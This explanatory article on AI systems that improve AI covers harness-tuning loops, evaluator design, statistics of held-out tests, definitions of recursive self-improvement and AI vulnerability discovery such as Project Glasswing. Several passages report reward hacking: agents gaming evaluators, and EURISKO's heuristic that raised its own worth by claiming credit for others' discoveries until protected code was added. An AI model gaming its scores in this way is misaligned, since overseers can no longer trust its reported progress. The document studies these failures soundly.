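# AI systems that improve AI in narrow domains, and how this differs from an intelligence explosion

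## The parts of an AI system and the loop that improves them

AI systems can help improve AI systems. A language model can rewrite its own instructions, tidy up what it has stored from earlier tasks, look for flaws in software, or speed up the code that trains its successor. Research on this has grown quickly. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) covers 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026, and 74 per cent of them date from 2026, though the search favoured recent work. Nearly all of these papers study a system that gets better at a chosen task, as scored by a fixed outside check.

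In the 1960s the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion", with each generation building a more capable one until machines far surpassed human ability. Today's narrow loops are described in similar terms. Whether they are early steps towards such an explosion or something different depends on which part of the system changes, what evaluates the change, how long the change lasts, and whether the mechanism that finds improvements also gets better.

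### The model and the harness

A present-day AI system is built around a model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text and other data. Training adjusts the model's weights, typically billions of numbers, which store what it has learned. On its own, a model takes in text and returns text. To open a file or run a program, it needs a harness, the software around it. The model and harness together make an agent. The model proposes an action, the harness carries it out and returns the result, and this repeats until the job is finished or a limit stops the run. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls the harness a scaffold and writes an agent as a pair, the weights θ and the scaffold Σ.

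In an agent that fixes software bugs, the instructions are the text the model receives before every job, such as a request to run the tests before finishing. The tools are the operations the model can call, such as reading a file or running a command. Memory is whatever the agent stores outside the model's weights for use in later tasks, such as a note that a certain project needs an older version of Python. The workflow is the order of steps, model calls and checks. For example, the agent might reproduce the bug, write a patch, test it, and try again if the test fails. Control code connects these parts. It also cuts old output when the text grows too long for the model to take in, and stops runs that keep repeating the same steps.

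*Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reviews controlled comparisons of the same model in different harnesses. The typical failures, such as stopping before any test or repeating a failed command, depended more on the harness than on the model family, and the amount of text the model processed per solved task could differ tenfold. An agent's score therefore always reflects the harness and the model together, as Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* also points out.

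Changing a model's weights requires further training, which takes time and a great deal of computing power and can shift the model's behaviour across many tasks at once. A harness is text and code, so a developer can edit it in minutes and undo the edit just as fast. Ren and colleagues describe weight updates as slower and more stable, and harness updates as easier to reverse and more tied to their context.

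### The evaluator and the improver

Neither part can improve without an evaluator, which takes a candidate (a patch, an answer or a whole new harness) and returns a score. For software, the evaluator is often a set of tests that the program passes or fails. Elsewhere it may be a proof checker, a second model with a marking scheme, or a person. Anthropic compares code, models and human experts as evaluators. Code is fast, cheap and repeatable, but it can reject valid solutions that its author did not foresee. A model can score open-ended work, but its scores vary from run to run and must be calibrated against human scores. Human experts set the standard but are slow and expensive, so a loop that needs hundreds of scores a day will use code wherever possible.

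What the evaluator checks also matters. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent may say in its final message that it has booked a flight, but the proper test is whether the reservation exists in the database.

The improver is the mechanism that proposes changes, has them scored and decides which to keep. Usually a language model drafts the changes, while ordinary code runs the tests and applies the rule for keeping them. The drafting model may be the agent's own or a separate one. Shah and Kathrotia see a need for a separate one when the agent's own model is small or specialised. They also want the grading scripts and logs kept in read-only storage beyond the agent's reach, to prevent gaming the evaluator, which means raising the score without achieving what it was meant to measure.

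### One round of the loop

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran such a loop in *Self-Harness*, keeping the weights and the evaluator fixed so that only the harness could change. They started with a deliberately bare harness, with a short instruction text and tools for handling files and running commands. One of their benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method) was Terminal-Bench 2.0, from which they used 64 of the 89 command-line tasks.

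Each round starts with the agent attempting a set of tasks while the system records every step. The system then sorts the failures by what the agent did wrong, since two runs can end in the same error message for different reasons. With MiniMax M2.5, one of three models in the study, the agent sometimes explored the data at length and finished without writing the required answer file. The same model, now acting as the improver, receives a summary of such patterns and drafts several small edits. One edit added an instruction to identify the required output at the start and create a rough version as early as possible. Another inserted an instruction after 50 tool messages to stop repeating the failed path.

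Each edit produces a separate candidate harness, which is tested on the tasks again. The system accepts an edit only if its candidate passes more tasks than the current harness on at least one of two task sets and no fewer on either. It then merges the accepted edits into the next harness, logs the rejected ones and repeats the process. By the end, MiniMax M2.5 passed 53.9 per cent of the tasks, up from 42.2 per cent, with its weights unchanged.

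Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, write a round of any such loop as

$$X^{(k+1)} = I^{(k)}\left(X^{(k)};\ \Phi^{(k)}\right)$$

X⁽ᵏ⁾ is version k of the thing being improved. This is the harness in the case above, and in other loops it is the weights, the memory or a single answer. Φ⁽ᵏ⁾ (phi) is the feedback, meaning the scores and anything else learned from the runs about where version k falls short. I⁽ᵏ⁾ is the improver, treated as a function that takes X⁽ᵏ⁾ and Φ⁽ᵏ⁾ and returns the next version, X⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾. If no candidate survives, X⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ is the same as X⁽ᵏ⁾.

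The subscript k on the I in the formula means that the improver can change from round to round. In a plain tuning loop, it stays the same. *Self-Harness* is a mixed case because the model drafts its edits while running inside the current harness, so a new harness may also change the next drafts, but the researchers fix the evaluator and the rule for keeping edits.

### How long a change lasts

An agent that writes a program, sees a test fail and corrects the program has completed the loop once. But the agent itself has not changed when the task ends, and it may well make the same mistake tomorrow. Chen and colleagues rank changes made during use by how long they last. A revised answer lasts only for the task, an adjustment of the weights for the current task lasts for a session, and changes to the harness, including its memory, accumulate. New weights from a regular training phase also persist.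 Liu and colleagues count a change as a lasting improvement of the agent only if it alters something the agent can use again, so saving the corrected program is not enough.

The distinction matters in practice because repeated attempts can look like improvement. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared repeated attempts with changes to the harness on Terminal-Bench 2.1, using three models and a budget of five attempts or five rounds of changes. The unaltered agent solved 67.6 per cent of the tasks in one try. It solved 82.0 per cent when it had five independent tries and a task counted as solved if any try passed the tests. After five rounds of changes to the harness, with the same test feedback, the agent solved 69.7 per cent in one try. On this benchmark, trying again raised the score far more than changing the harness did, but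 it left nothing that could help with the next task. Changing the harness did better on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules agents must work out by playing. An agent that could rewrite its harness during play, adding tools and notes, scored 77.5, against 43.3 for one that could only revise its attempts.

### Who checks the change

Chen and colleagues distinguish three levels of human oversight. In a human-in-the-loop system, a person reviews each change before it takes effect, as when a programmer reads an AI's patch before accepting it. In a human-on-the-loop system, the system uses an automatic signal to evaluate each change, and a person audits the results and decides what goes into use. In a closed loop, the system generates, validates and applies its own changes without human review.

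In nearly all of the survey's 1,250 papers, a person audits an automatic signal. The same is true of *Self-Harness*, where no one approved the individual edits, but the researchers chose the tasks, fixed the evaluator and examined the surviving edits afterwards. Bounded self-improvement, in which a chosen part is improved against a fixed, external evaluator, usually has this arrangement too. Closed loops are rare in the survey, but it is harder to tell how rare they are in practice, because a single annotator sorted the papers, largely by keyword rules, and AI companies' internal work is visible only as far as they publish it.

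If an auditor looks only at scores, any flaws in them carry over to the audit, so it is worth working out what a higher score is useful for.

### What a higher score is worth

In a hypothetical example, a developer randomly splits 200 tasks into 100 tuning tasks and 100 held-out tasks. The improver may use the tuning tasks as it likes. The developer keeps the held-out tasks away from the improver and uses them only to check whether a gain is real. The agent initially passes 60 tasks in each set. The improver then tries a number of changes and settles on one. With that change, the agent passes 66 of the tuning tasks and 63 of the held-out tasks.

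The 66 is the wrong figure to report, because the improver picked this change for doing well on these same tasks. The score therefore partly reflects luck and how well the change happens to suit these tasks. Even if all the candidates are equally good, one can lead by luck. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a record of experiments with small coding agents, puts this false lead at 2.4 points on average when developers screen five equal variants against the old version.

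Held-out tasks are free of both effects as long as nobody used them in choosing. The best estimate of the gain is therefore three points. Is that distinguishable from nothing? Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the arithmetic. Treat the tasks as a random draw from all tasks of their kind. A pass rate p on n tasks then has a standard error, the typical size of a chance deviation, of

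$$\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$$

which is 4.9 points for 60 out of 100 and 4.8 for 63. If the two scores came from separate sets of tasks, these errors would combine to √(4.9² + 4.8²), or about 6.9 points. The usual 95 per cent interval, 1.96 standard errors to either side, would run from a loss of 10.5 points to a gain of 16.5.

Both versions attempted the same tasks, however, and Miller recommends comparing them task by task, which removes the variation that comes from some tasks being easy for both. The result then depends on how many tasks changed in each direction, which can't be determined from the two totals. Say the new version solves eight tasks that the old one failed, and fails five that the old one solved. The standard error of the difference drops to 3.6 points, and the interval runs from about −4 to +10. Even in the most favorable case, where three tasks change from fail to pass and none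 changes back, chance could still explain the gain. If each change were equally likely to go either way, all three would be gains one time in eight. With eight gains and five losses per hundred tasks, the developer would need roughly 550 held-out tasks for the interval around a three-point gain to exclude zero.

Part of this noise comes from the agent, which behaves differently from run to run. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran unchanged agents ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, which are repairs to real software projects. The gap between an agent's highest and lowest scores was 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the agent. More runs reduce this noise but not the uncertainty from the choice of tasks, and *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of engineering work in unfamiliar code, reports the two separately. The two can lead to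 different conclusions about whether a new version is better. In one comparison in *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, a new version scored 4.1 points higher on 128 tasks from 19 software projects, a lead of 2.9 standard deviations of run-to-run noise. The same lead failed the stricter test of whether it would carry over to other projects (p = 0.0405, against a limit of 0.025).

So the developer in the example can call the change promising but unproven, and should not promise a six-point gain. The drop from six points to three is also only weak evidence that the improver fitted the change to its tuning tasks, because a three-point difference between two such gains is well within the noise.

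Held-out tasks can also become less reliable as a test if they are used to select edits. In *Self-Harness*, the model that drafted the edits never saw the second task set, but the rule for keeping edits relied on it, so the rise there from 40.5 to 61.9 per cent for MiniMax M2.5 is not an independent measure of improvement. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by splitting Terminal-Bench into 45 tasks for tuning, 10 for choosing among the resulting harnesses and 34 for the final test. The average gain across three models on the final test was zero, although a test with so few tasks could easily miss a gain of a few points. *HarnessCompass* (2026) describes a split that comes closer to the number of tasks needed to detect such gains, with 50 for tuning and 450 for the check.

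A larger held-out set still shares the quirks of the benchmark it comes from. *Bad Genius* (2026) separates shortcuts that work only on a particular task, which held-out tasks expose, from shortcuts that exploit a regularity of the whole benchmark, which still work on held-out tasks. The experiments in *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) therefore add five further benchmarks that were not used in the first stage of tuning. The hypothetical developer has not tested on other benchmarks, so the three-point gain, if real, is shown only for this kind of task with this model. It is also a gain in the agent's performance. The improver that found the change may be no better than before, and neither score measures whether it will find the next one more easily.

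## Bounded and recursive self-improvement told apart

In *Self-Harness*, the agent passed more command-line tasks by the end, but the tests and the rule for accepting edits stayed as the researchers had written them. A loop like this is bounded because its scores come from a fixed, external evaluator that it cannot edit. Recursive self-improvement, in the sense required for Good's argument, also makes the system better at producing the next improvement.

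### Three separate bounds

Anyone who sets up a bounded loop has to decide what the loop may change and who or what judges the changes. In *Self-Harness*, the loop could change only the harness. The judge always scores a particular kind of work, such as command-line tasks, so the domain is bounded too, and a higher score is evidence mainly about that work.

Chen and colleagues call such loops "bounded self-refinement" and describe them as convergent. With a fixed test, this is because once an agent passes all 64 tasks, no further change can raise its score, so the score can no longer distinguish a better agent from an equally good one. They contrast this with open-ended self-improvement, in which the loop also alters "the criteria or machinery of improvement itself" and no fixed outside standard remains.

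Many systems fit neither description well, because a developer can loosen one bound and keep the others. Hyperagents, one of the systems that Liu and colleagues review, can edit both the agent that does the tasks and the program that generates new agents. This gives it a very wide choice of what to change, but Liu and colleagues caution that it does not let the system change every evaluation or acceptance rule. The Red Queen Gödel Machine loosens the bound on the judge. Its designers observe that earlier self-improving agents assume a benchmark stays valid as the agent gets better, so they let the evaluators evolve along with the agents.

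The most instructive mixed case in the survey by Chen and colleagues is A-Evolve-Training, a system that ran the post-training (the training that follows the initial training on text) of a model with 30 billion weights. Over four rounds and several weeks, it proposed changes to the data and the training recipe, launched the runs, read the results and decided what to keep, all without human involvement. The resulting model scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard and ranked eighth among roughly 4,000, while the best human entry scored 0.87.

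Partway through, the system detected that candidates kept setting records on its own development metric without improving on the leaderboard. It changed its search policy and began to penalize candidates that scored high on that metric. The loop was therefore open in one part of its evaluation, since the system revised how it interpreted its own signals. But the leaderboard, the only outside target the system could check its metric against, stayed fixed, and people had specified the objective and the range of things to try.

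### Rival definitions

Sources agree less about the word "recursive". Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) uses the term for a whole process in which more capable AI does more research, the research produces more capable AI, and no step needs a human. The institute calls the growing delegation of research work to AI systems AI R&D automation, and recursive self-improvement is its end point. The two definitions mostly describe the same future, but the institute's would also cover a group of different systems that divide the work between them, none of which builds its own successor.

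Both definitions are about who does the work, and neither requires progress to speed up. *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, does include a similar requirement. It defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system improving its own architecture, training process or code, and then using the improved version to make further improvements, so that the gains compound.

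The technical surveys look at which part of the system changes. Liu and colleagues call a loop recursive when it modifies the improver and later rounds use the modified version, even if people supervise it and the system is small. STOP, for example, is a program that uses a language model to improve other programs and can also edit its own improvement code, so it counts as recursive under their definition. It falls far short of Anthropic's definition and the AI Security Institute's, because its language model stays the same and people supply the model, the tasks and the scoring.

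In a hypothetical opposite case, a company asks its model to build a better version of itself, and the model does so without help. The company sells the new model but keeps the old one, which it has already vetted, in charge of research. The old model produces another successor every year. Each round meets Anthropic's definition, but the model doing the improving never changes, so the loop is not recursive in the surveys' sense and the gains do not compound.

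The two surveys differ on what separates bounded from recursive self-improvement. Chen and colleagues call a system recursive only if no fixed external standard remains. By that definition, STOP is still bounded, because its scoring function never changes. Liu and colleagues also count systems that rewrite part of the improver while an outer rule stays fixed, as nearly all their working examples do.

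The press sometimes uses the term even more loosely. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) applies it to AI "contributing to speeding up the research and development of AI itself", which Anthropic says it already sees. The article also reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a more than 60 per cent chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028. Clark meant a system that is told to make a better version of itself and does so alone, so a reader who applied the looser sense to his forecast would wrongly conclude that it had already come true when he made it.

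The definitions that mention the next round matter for Good's argument because an explosion requires each generation to help develop the next. Full autonomy also matters, because people then stop taking part in each generation's design. Anthropic worries that faults in today's models could then grow from one generation to the next without anyone understanding them.

### What falls outside

Ordinary training changes a model's weights enormously, but hardly anyone would call it self-improvement, because an algorithm that people wrote adjusts the weights to reduce errors on data that people chose. Training doesn't change that algorithm. The distinction is less clear when the model supplies the data. In STaR, a method from 2022, a model writes out its reasoning on many problems. The system keeps the reasoning that reached correct answers, trains the model further on it, and repeats. The model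 takes part in its own improvement, but the system still checks its answers against known answers that the model didn't supply.

Repeating such training does not make it recursive. Chen and colleagues cite researchers who described a problem in industrial practice that they called "scientific amnesia". Models that went through one training campaign after another could retain what earlier campaigns had taught them, but the pipeline accumulated no knowledge of how to run the next campaign.

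Automated machine learning uses a search program to try many network designs or training settings and keep the best. If the search is for an image classifier, the winner can classify images but cannot run the next search, so the search program itself does not improve. POISE comes closer to recursive self-improvement because it uses AI to propose and test new algorithms for training language models, and those algorithms could in principle be used to train the next model that proposes algorithms. The newsletter Turing Post describes most current work labeled recursive as closer to automated engineering and automated research than to AI inventing new kinds of neural network. It reserves "true" recursive self-improvement for changes to the model-building process itself, including data, architectures and training methods.

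Revising a single answer is easier to rule out as recursive self-improvement than AI-assisted programming is, because the agent starts the next task unchanged. When an engineer at an AI company accepts a patch that a model wrote for the training software, the model has contributed to its successor. Anthropic reports that its model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged as of May 2026. The company says it has not yet reached recursive self-improvement, because people still choose which problems to work on and which results to trust. That is correct by the company's own definition. Whether the gains already compound while people make those choices is a separate, empirical question.

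### A compiler, a Go program and EURISKO

A compiler translates the source code that programmers write into instructions a machine can run, and an optimising compiler also makes the resulting program faster. Since a compiler is itself a program, it can compile itself. Let S be the source code of an optimising compiler and A an older, cruder compiler. A translates S into a working compiler C₁, which produces fast programs but runs slowly itself, because A did the translating. C₁ then translates S into C₂, which runs fast. So far this looks like self-improvement, and the obvious next step is to have C₂ translate S again. But C₁ and C₂ follow the same rules, since they come from the same source, and so they turn S into the same output:

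$$C_3 = C_2(S) = C_1(S) = C_2$$

If C₁ needs ten minutes for the job and C₂ needs six, C₃ will also need six. The build process for GCC, a widely used compiler, uses this as a check. It compares the last two versions, and a difference between them points to a bug.

The compiler builds its own replacement, which takes over the job and does it faster. But the compiler cannot write new optimisations into S. All the optimisations it uses were there before the first pass, so a faster compiler only produces the same result sooner. The word "designing" in Anthropic's definition matters because a system that only builds its successor, from a design it cannot change, will stop improving almost at once.

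AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, went a good deal further. It learned the board game Go without any human games to study. Its neural network looks at a position and gives a probability for each move, p, and an estimate of who will win, v. Before each move a search procedure uses the network to explore possible continuations, 1,600 times in all, and arrives at better move probabilities, π, than the network gave on its own. The program plays both sides to the end, which yields the result z (a win or a loss). Training then adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce

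$$\ell = (z - v)^2 - \pi^{\top}\log p + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term pulls the network's estimate of the winner towards the actual result. The second pulls its move probabilities towards those the search produced, and the third, scaled by a small constant c, discourages large weights. The improved network then guides the next search, which finds better moves to learn from.

This is real recursion, because the network is part of its own improver, and a stronger network makes the improver stronger. But the loop is bounded in every respect. Only the weights change, while the search procedure, the training formula and the network's layout stay fixed. A new network takes over the self-play only if it wins more than 55 per cent of 400 games against the current one. The value of z comes from the rules of Go, which the program cannot change. Self-improvement can therefore be both recursive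 and bounded.

The recursion also did not lead to runaway growth. AlphaGo Zero started from random moves, and after three days and 4.9 million games it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Most of that progress came in the first day and a half, and then it slowed. The system kept getting better at finding improvements, but not fast enough to offset how much harder they became to find. Its skill was of no use outside Go, including for designing a better version of AlphaGo Zero.

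EURISKO had almost the opposite arrangement. Douglas Lenat built it in the late 1970s and early 1980s out of heuristics, which are rules of thumb such as looking at extreme cases. It stored the heuristics in the same form as the concepts they worked on, so a heuristic could examine, alter and create other heuristics. Each had a numerical worth, and the program spent more time on those with high worth. Lenat used it to design fleets for a science-fiction war game, and its fleets won the national tournament in 1981 and again in 1982, after the organisers had changed the rules. He had reviewed the program's results and steered it, and he credited the win about 60 per cent to himself and 40 per cent to EURISKO.

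EURISKO could change its own improver, which meets the surveys' criterion. At first it could also change its own scoring, and one heuristic quickly rose to nearly the highest possible worth. Lenat found that whenever another heuristic made a valuable discovery, this one added its own name to the list of discoverers. The program could have altered any safeguard written into the same code, so Lenat had to restore a bound by adding a small layer of protected code that the rest of the program could not modify. Another heuristic called for deleting all machine-made heuristics as worthless, and it was among the first that EURISKO deleted.

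EURISKO could change its own rules, but this did not lead to runaway improvement. New heuristics became harder to find, and in the mid-1980s Lenat turned to Cyc, a project to write down common-sense knowledge by hand, because he believed that programs like EURISKO had too little knowledge to work with. EURISKO is one old program with a very small store of knowledge, so its failure is weak evidence about what a present-day model could do. It does show that letting a system rewrite its improver is not enough. The new improver also has to be better, which requires good ideas and a score that the system cannot raise without actually improving.

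### What the "self" refers to

In all these examples it is a little unclear what is improving itself. The writer Eryk Salvaggio bases an objection on this ambiguity in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). He takes up a point from the survey by Chen and colleagues that anyone who builds such a loop is betting that an automatic score can replace a person's judgment. He argues that so-called self-improvement is only as good as the score used for each task, and that our idea of what a system can do depends on where we draw its boundary.

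Self-improvement is hard to define because it depends on where we draw the system's boundary. *Self-Harness* involves no self-improvement if the system is only the model's weights, since they never changed. If the system is a whole company, then any chip maker that designs new chips on computers containing its old ones has been improving itself for decades.

The best reply is to drop the word "self" and describe the structure of the loop, as the definitions in the technical surveys allow. In the notation of Liu and colleagues, one can ask which component X changed, which improver I changed it, and whether X does any of I's work in the next round. If it does, the loop is recursive, whether or not the new version is the same "self" as the old one. Good's argument doesn't depend on a self either. It concerns machines that design better machines, and it would still apply if a successor had entirely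 different weights.

This keeps the concept usable, but Salvaggio is partly right, because the claim that "AI is improving itself" has no definite meaning until the speaker names the parts. A loop also needs something that can change the signal it follows when that signal stops being useful. Salvaggio doubts that current models can do this well, and no definition can settle whether they can. He cites an experiment in which models tackled research questions from unpublished papers and the human researchers graded the results. The models could build the experimental set-up, but they did not change course when an approach had plainly failed. A-Evolve-Training is a partial counterexample because it detected that its metric had gone wrong, although it had a leaderboard to check against.

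### Where the published work lies

Chen and colleagues sorted their 1,250 papers, nearly all of them about bounded loops, by what improves:

| What improves | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The system during use: its answers, harness, memory, or weights adjusted on the spot | 393 | 31% |
| The model's weights, in a training phase that uses its own data or rewards | 340 | 27% |
| The evaluator | 318 | 25% |
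| The research process | 139 | 11% |
| None of these: theory, limits and safety | 60 | 5% |

Closed loops are rare in every category. According to Chen and colleagues, bounded improvement gradually becomes open-ended when a system combines a closed loop with a changing evaluator, and so rewrites its own definition of "better".

The shares are a rough guide at best. An initial search found 871 of the papers, and Chen and colleagues then added 379 from areas they thought it had missed. One of these areas was work on evaluators, so that category is large partly because they searched for such work. About 54 of the added papers are off topic but still counted.

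The map is also hard to use for finding recursion, because it classifies each paper by the part that changes, whereas recursion shows up only over several rounds of changes to one system. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this. A system that improved its answers, then its evaluator and then its research method would occupy three separate places on their map, with no record that all three were the same system. The scarcity of open-ended loops is still informative, because such a system would have to appear among the closed loops, and few papers appear there.

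The reasons for this clustering are a matter of conjecture. Chen and colleagues suggest that one possible reason is that a study of revised answers needs only paid access to a model, while automating research takes far more computing power and time. They also suspect that researchers favor areas where results are easy to check. In code and mathematics, a program can run the tests or verify the proof within seconds, so experiments are quick to do and easy to publish.

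## Automated vulnerability discovery

A software vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a program do things its owner has not allowed, such as showing them another user's files or letting them in without a password. Most bugs are not vulnerabilities, because they inconvenience users without letting an outsider do anything unauthorized. Security researchers rate the severity of vulnerabilities on a standard scale from 0 to 10, where scores from 7 up to 9 are high and scores of 9 or above are critical.

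Defenders search the code for flaws, confirm which ones are real, report those privately to the program's maintainers, and wait for a repair. By convention, they withhold the details for up to 90 days so that users can update before attackers learn of the flaw. Silvanovich (2026) lists the steps of a repair in *How to fix a bug in a fix*, written for Project Zero, a Google team that looks for vulnerabilities in widely used software. Developers write and review a patch, and testers check that it removes the flaw without breaking anything else. Outside partners, such as mobile phone carriers, may have to approve the update. Users then have to install the update and sometimes restart.

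AI has so far changed the search for vulnerabilities the most. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) credits Big Sleep, a joint project of Project Zero and Google DeepMind, with the first discovery of an exploitable memory flaw by a language-model agent. Big Sleep found the flaw in the database program SQLite in 2024. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that models found under 20 per cent of the vulnerabilities in CyberGym, an academic benchmark, at the start of 2025 and over 85 per cent in 2026.

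### What running the code can settle

A vulnerability report is a claim that a certain input will make a program do something forbidden. An agent can test the claim by running the program with that input in a sandbox, an isolated environment, and recording what happens. A report that sounds convincing but is wrong fails this test, so vulnerability discovery has a stronger evaluator than essay writing, where scores depend on opinion.

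Wang, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Self-Evolving Playbooks for Agentic Security Auditing*, grade this evidence in three levels. At the top level, a run demonstrates the full security consequence. At the middle level, a run reaches the faulty code without demonstrating harm. At the bottom level, the report describes a real flaw but has no working demonstration.

Running the code cannot establish whether the behaviour an agent reports matters. When researchers reported flaws to maintainers, some replied that they had intended the behaviour for trusted users. Running the code also cannot reveal what an agent missed. Nobody has a complete list of the flaws in a real project, so an audit that finds nothing may mean that the code is sound or that the auditor is poor. Researchers therefore test agents on old versions of programs whose flaws have since appeared in public advisories.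 This gives them a known answer to check against, but an agent that finds a different real flaw is scored as having missed. In one case an agent missed the target but found another vulnerability, which a later advisory confirmed.

### Checking the code beneath AI systems

Finding flaws in software such as web servers might improve AI in three ways. AI can check the code that AI systems are built on, an agent can use its successes and failures to rewrite its own instructions and memory, and developers can turn bugs into training tasks.

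Anthropic uses an automated reviewer, based on Claude, to check proposed changes to its code for bugs and security flaws before they go in. In a retrospective test, Anthropic found that automated review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chat website. This is useful because skilled engineers had missed those bugs. But the figure covers only bugs that had already caused trouble. It also doesn't account for false alarms, and a reviewer that flagged every change would have caught all the bugs. Claude now writes most of the company's code, so the reviewer may miss the same kinds of bugs that Claude introduces. A more reliable website also does not make the next Claude more capable, except by leaving engineers more time for other work.

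Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026, applies AI to other organisations' software. Anthropic began by giving about 50 partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, which it had held back from general release because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting flaws. Anthropic and its partners found more than ten thousand vulnerabilities of high or critical severity in about a month, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Claude model. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. Much of its own infrastructure depends on them, so part of Glasswing checks software that AI systems rely on.

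Anthropic soon found flaws faster than maintainers fixed them. By late May, it had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75. Anthropic pointed out that many reports were less than 90 days old and that some patches appear without announcement. It also acknowledged that maintainers, many of them volunteers, were overloaded and that some had asked it to slow down. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier found "something fishy" about the data and objected that Anthropic would not release the details.

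The gap was still wide in the autumn. Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals for its open-source work on a dashboard, here as of 2 November:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates that Claude models produced | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about one in eight of the findings they received. About 3,225 of the reports had gone to them without outside review.

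*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, reports only 217 fixes. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an analysis on a German technology site, traces the difference to two ways of counting. The lower number covers entries that Anthropic's public ledger marks as fixed, while the higher one includes every fix that maintainers have released, even if they never replied to the report. The higher number is the better measure of repair. VulnCheck also reports that between 8 September and 2 November the number of candidates grew by 11,813 and the number of fixes in the ledger by only 15. The age of the reports explains much of this. Over the same weeks the ledger, which lists findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report, grew from 2,736 entries to 7,349, so a large share of the reports were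 less than 90 days old. Still, 15 new fixes is few for a ledger that already had 2,736 entries in September.

The critics also doubt the quality of the findings. The outside firms confirmed 94.2 per cent of what they reviewed, but according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), that rate includes duplicates and real bugs that maintainers do not intend to fix. The firms also prioritise findings that look serious, so the rate may not hold for the 83 per cent of candidates they have not reviewed. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, analysed 34 of the 45 reports he received from Anthropic. He rejected 19 as not vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low severity. This is only one project, but it makes 94.2 per cent a poor guide to what a maintainer will receive.

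Anthropic has since put more resources into repair. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced $35 million in credits for securing open-source software. Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* reports that in October the company merged Glasswing with its programme for vetted security professionals into three tiers of access. The same month, Anthropic opened a scanning service that maintainers can join. This reduces the work for Anthropic's reviewers, but maintainers still have to sort the findings.

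Companies that fix their own code can patch vulnerabilities faster. Anthropic's Claude Security scans a customer's code and suggests patches, each of which a person must approve. In the three weeks after its release, Claude Opus 4.7 helped patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities.

OpenAI offers comparable tools. It launched one called Aardvark in late 2025, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic adds AI vulnerability scanning to Claude Code*, and its Codex Security product scans a project, tests possible flaws and proposes fixes. In October 2026, Silvanovich at Google wrote a guide to the systems that large vendors use to rush out urgent fixes. Those systems handle small numbers of vulnerabilities, so they don't help with thousands of reports at once.

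Patching a flaw does not change the model that found it or the harness around that model. Mozilla's repairs to Firefox, for example, do not make Mythos Preview better at its next search. In code review and in Glasswing, people use AI to improve software, including some that AI companies rely on.

### Agents that rewrite their own audit methods

For an agent to get better at finding flaws, something from one search has to carry over to the next. Walischewski, Zizzo and Webster, in *SIVA*, built an agent that uses its memory of earlier attempts to rewrite its instructions. In five rounds its F1 score rose from 58 to 95 per cent. F1 combines precision P, the share of an agent's alarms that are correct, with recall R, the share of the real flaws that it catches:

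$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Suppose a test contains 100 flaws. An agent that catches 87 of them but raises 200 alarms has a precision of 43.5 per cent, a recall of 87 per cent and an F1 of 58 per cent. An agent that catches 58 flaws with 100 alarms gets the same F1, though its user would have far fewer false alarms to check. An F1 of 95 per cent requires both precision and recall to be above 90 per cent, so SIVA's final score means that it rarely missed a flaw or raised a false alarm on its test data.

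The earlier multi-agent systems may be a low bar for comparison. They scored about 53 per cent, but an agent that flags every sample would score 67 per cent on a test where half the samples contain a flaw. SIVA's 93 per cent across seven programming languages is more reassuring, because it makes it less likely that the agent had only learned the quirks of one language.

*MetaVul* (Ceka, Garg and colleagues, 2026) uses a pairwise test in which an agent must tell vulnerable code from a very similar repaired version, so flagging everything earns no credit. The system rewrites the agent's harness in response to scores. Its largest gain on held-out samples was 25.8 percentage points, with DeepSeek V4 Flash.

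The agent in either of these tests judges code that someone has already picked out. In EvoHunt, which Wang, Ng and colleagues built, the agent has to search a whole project and back up what it finds. The researchers kept the model and the software around it unchanged, and let the system change only a "playbook", a set of text files on how to conduct an audit.

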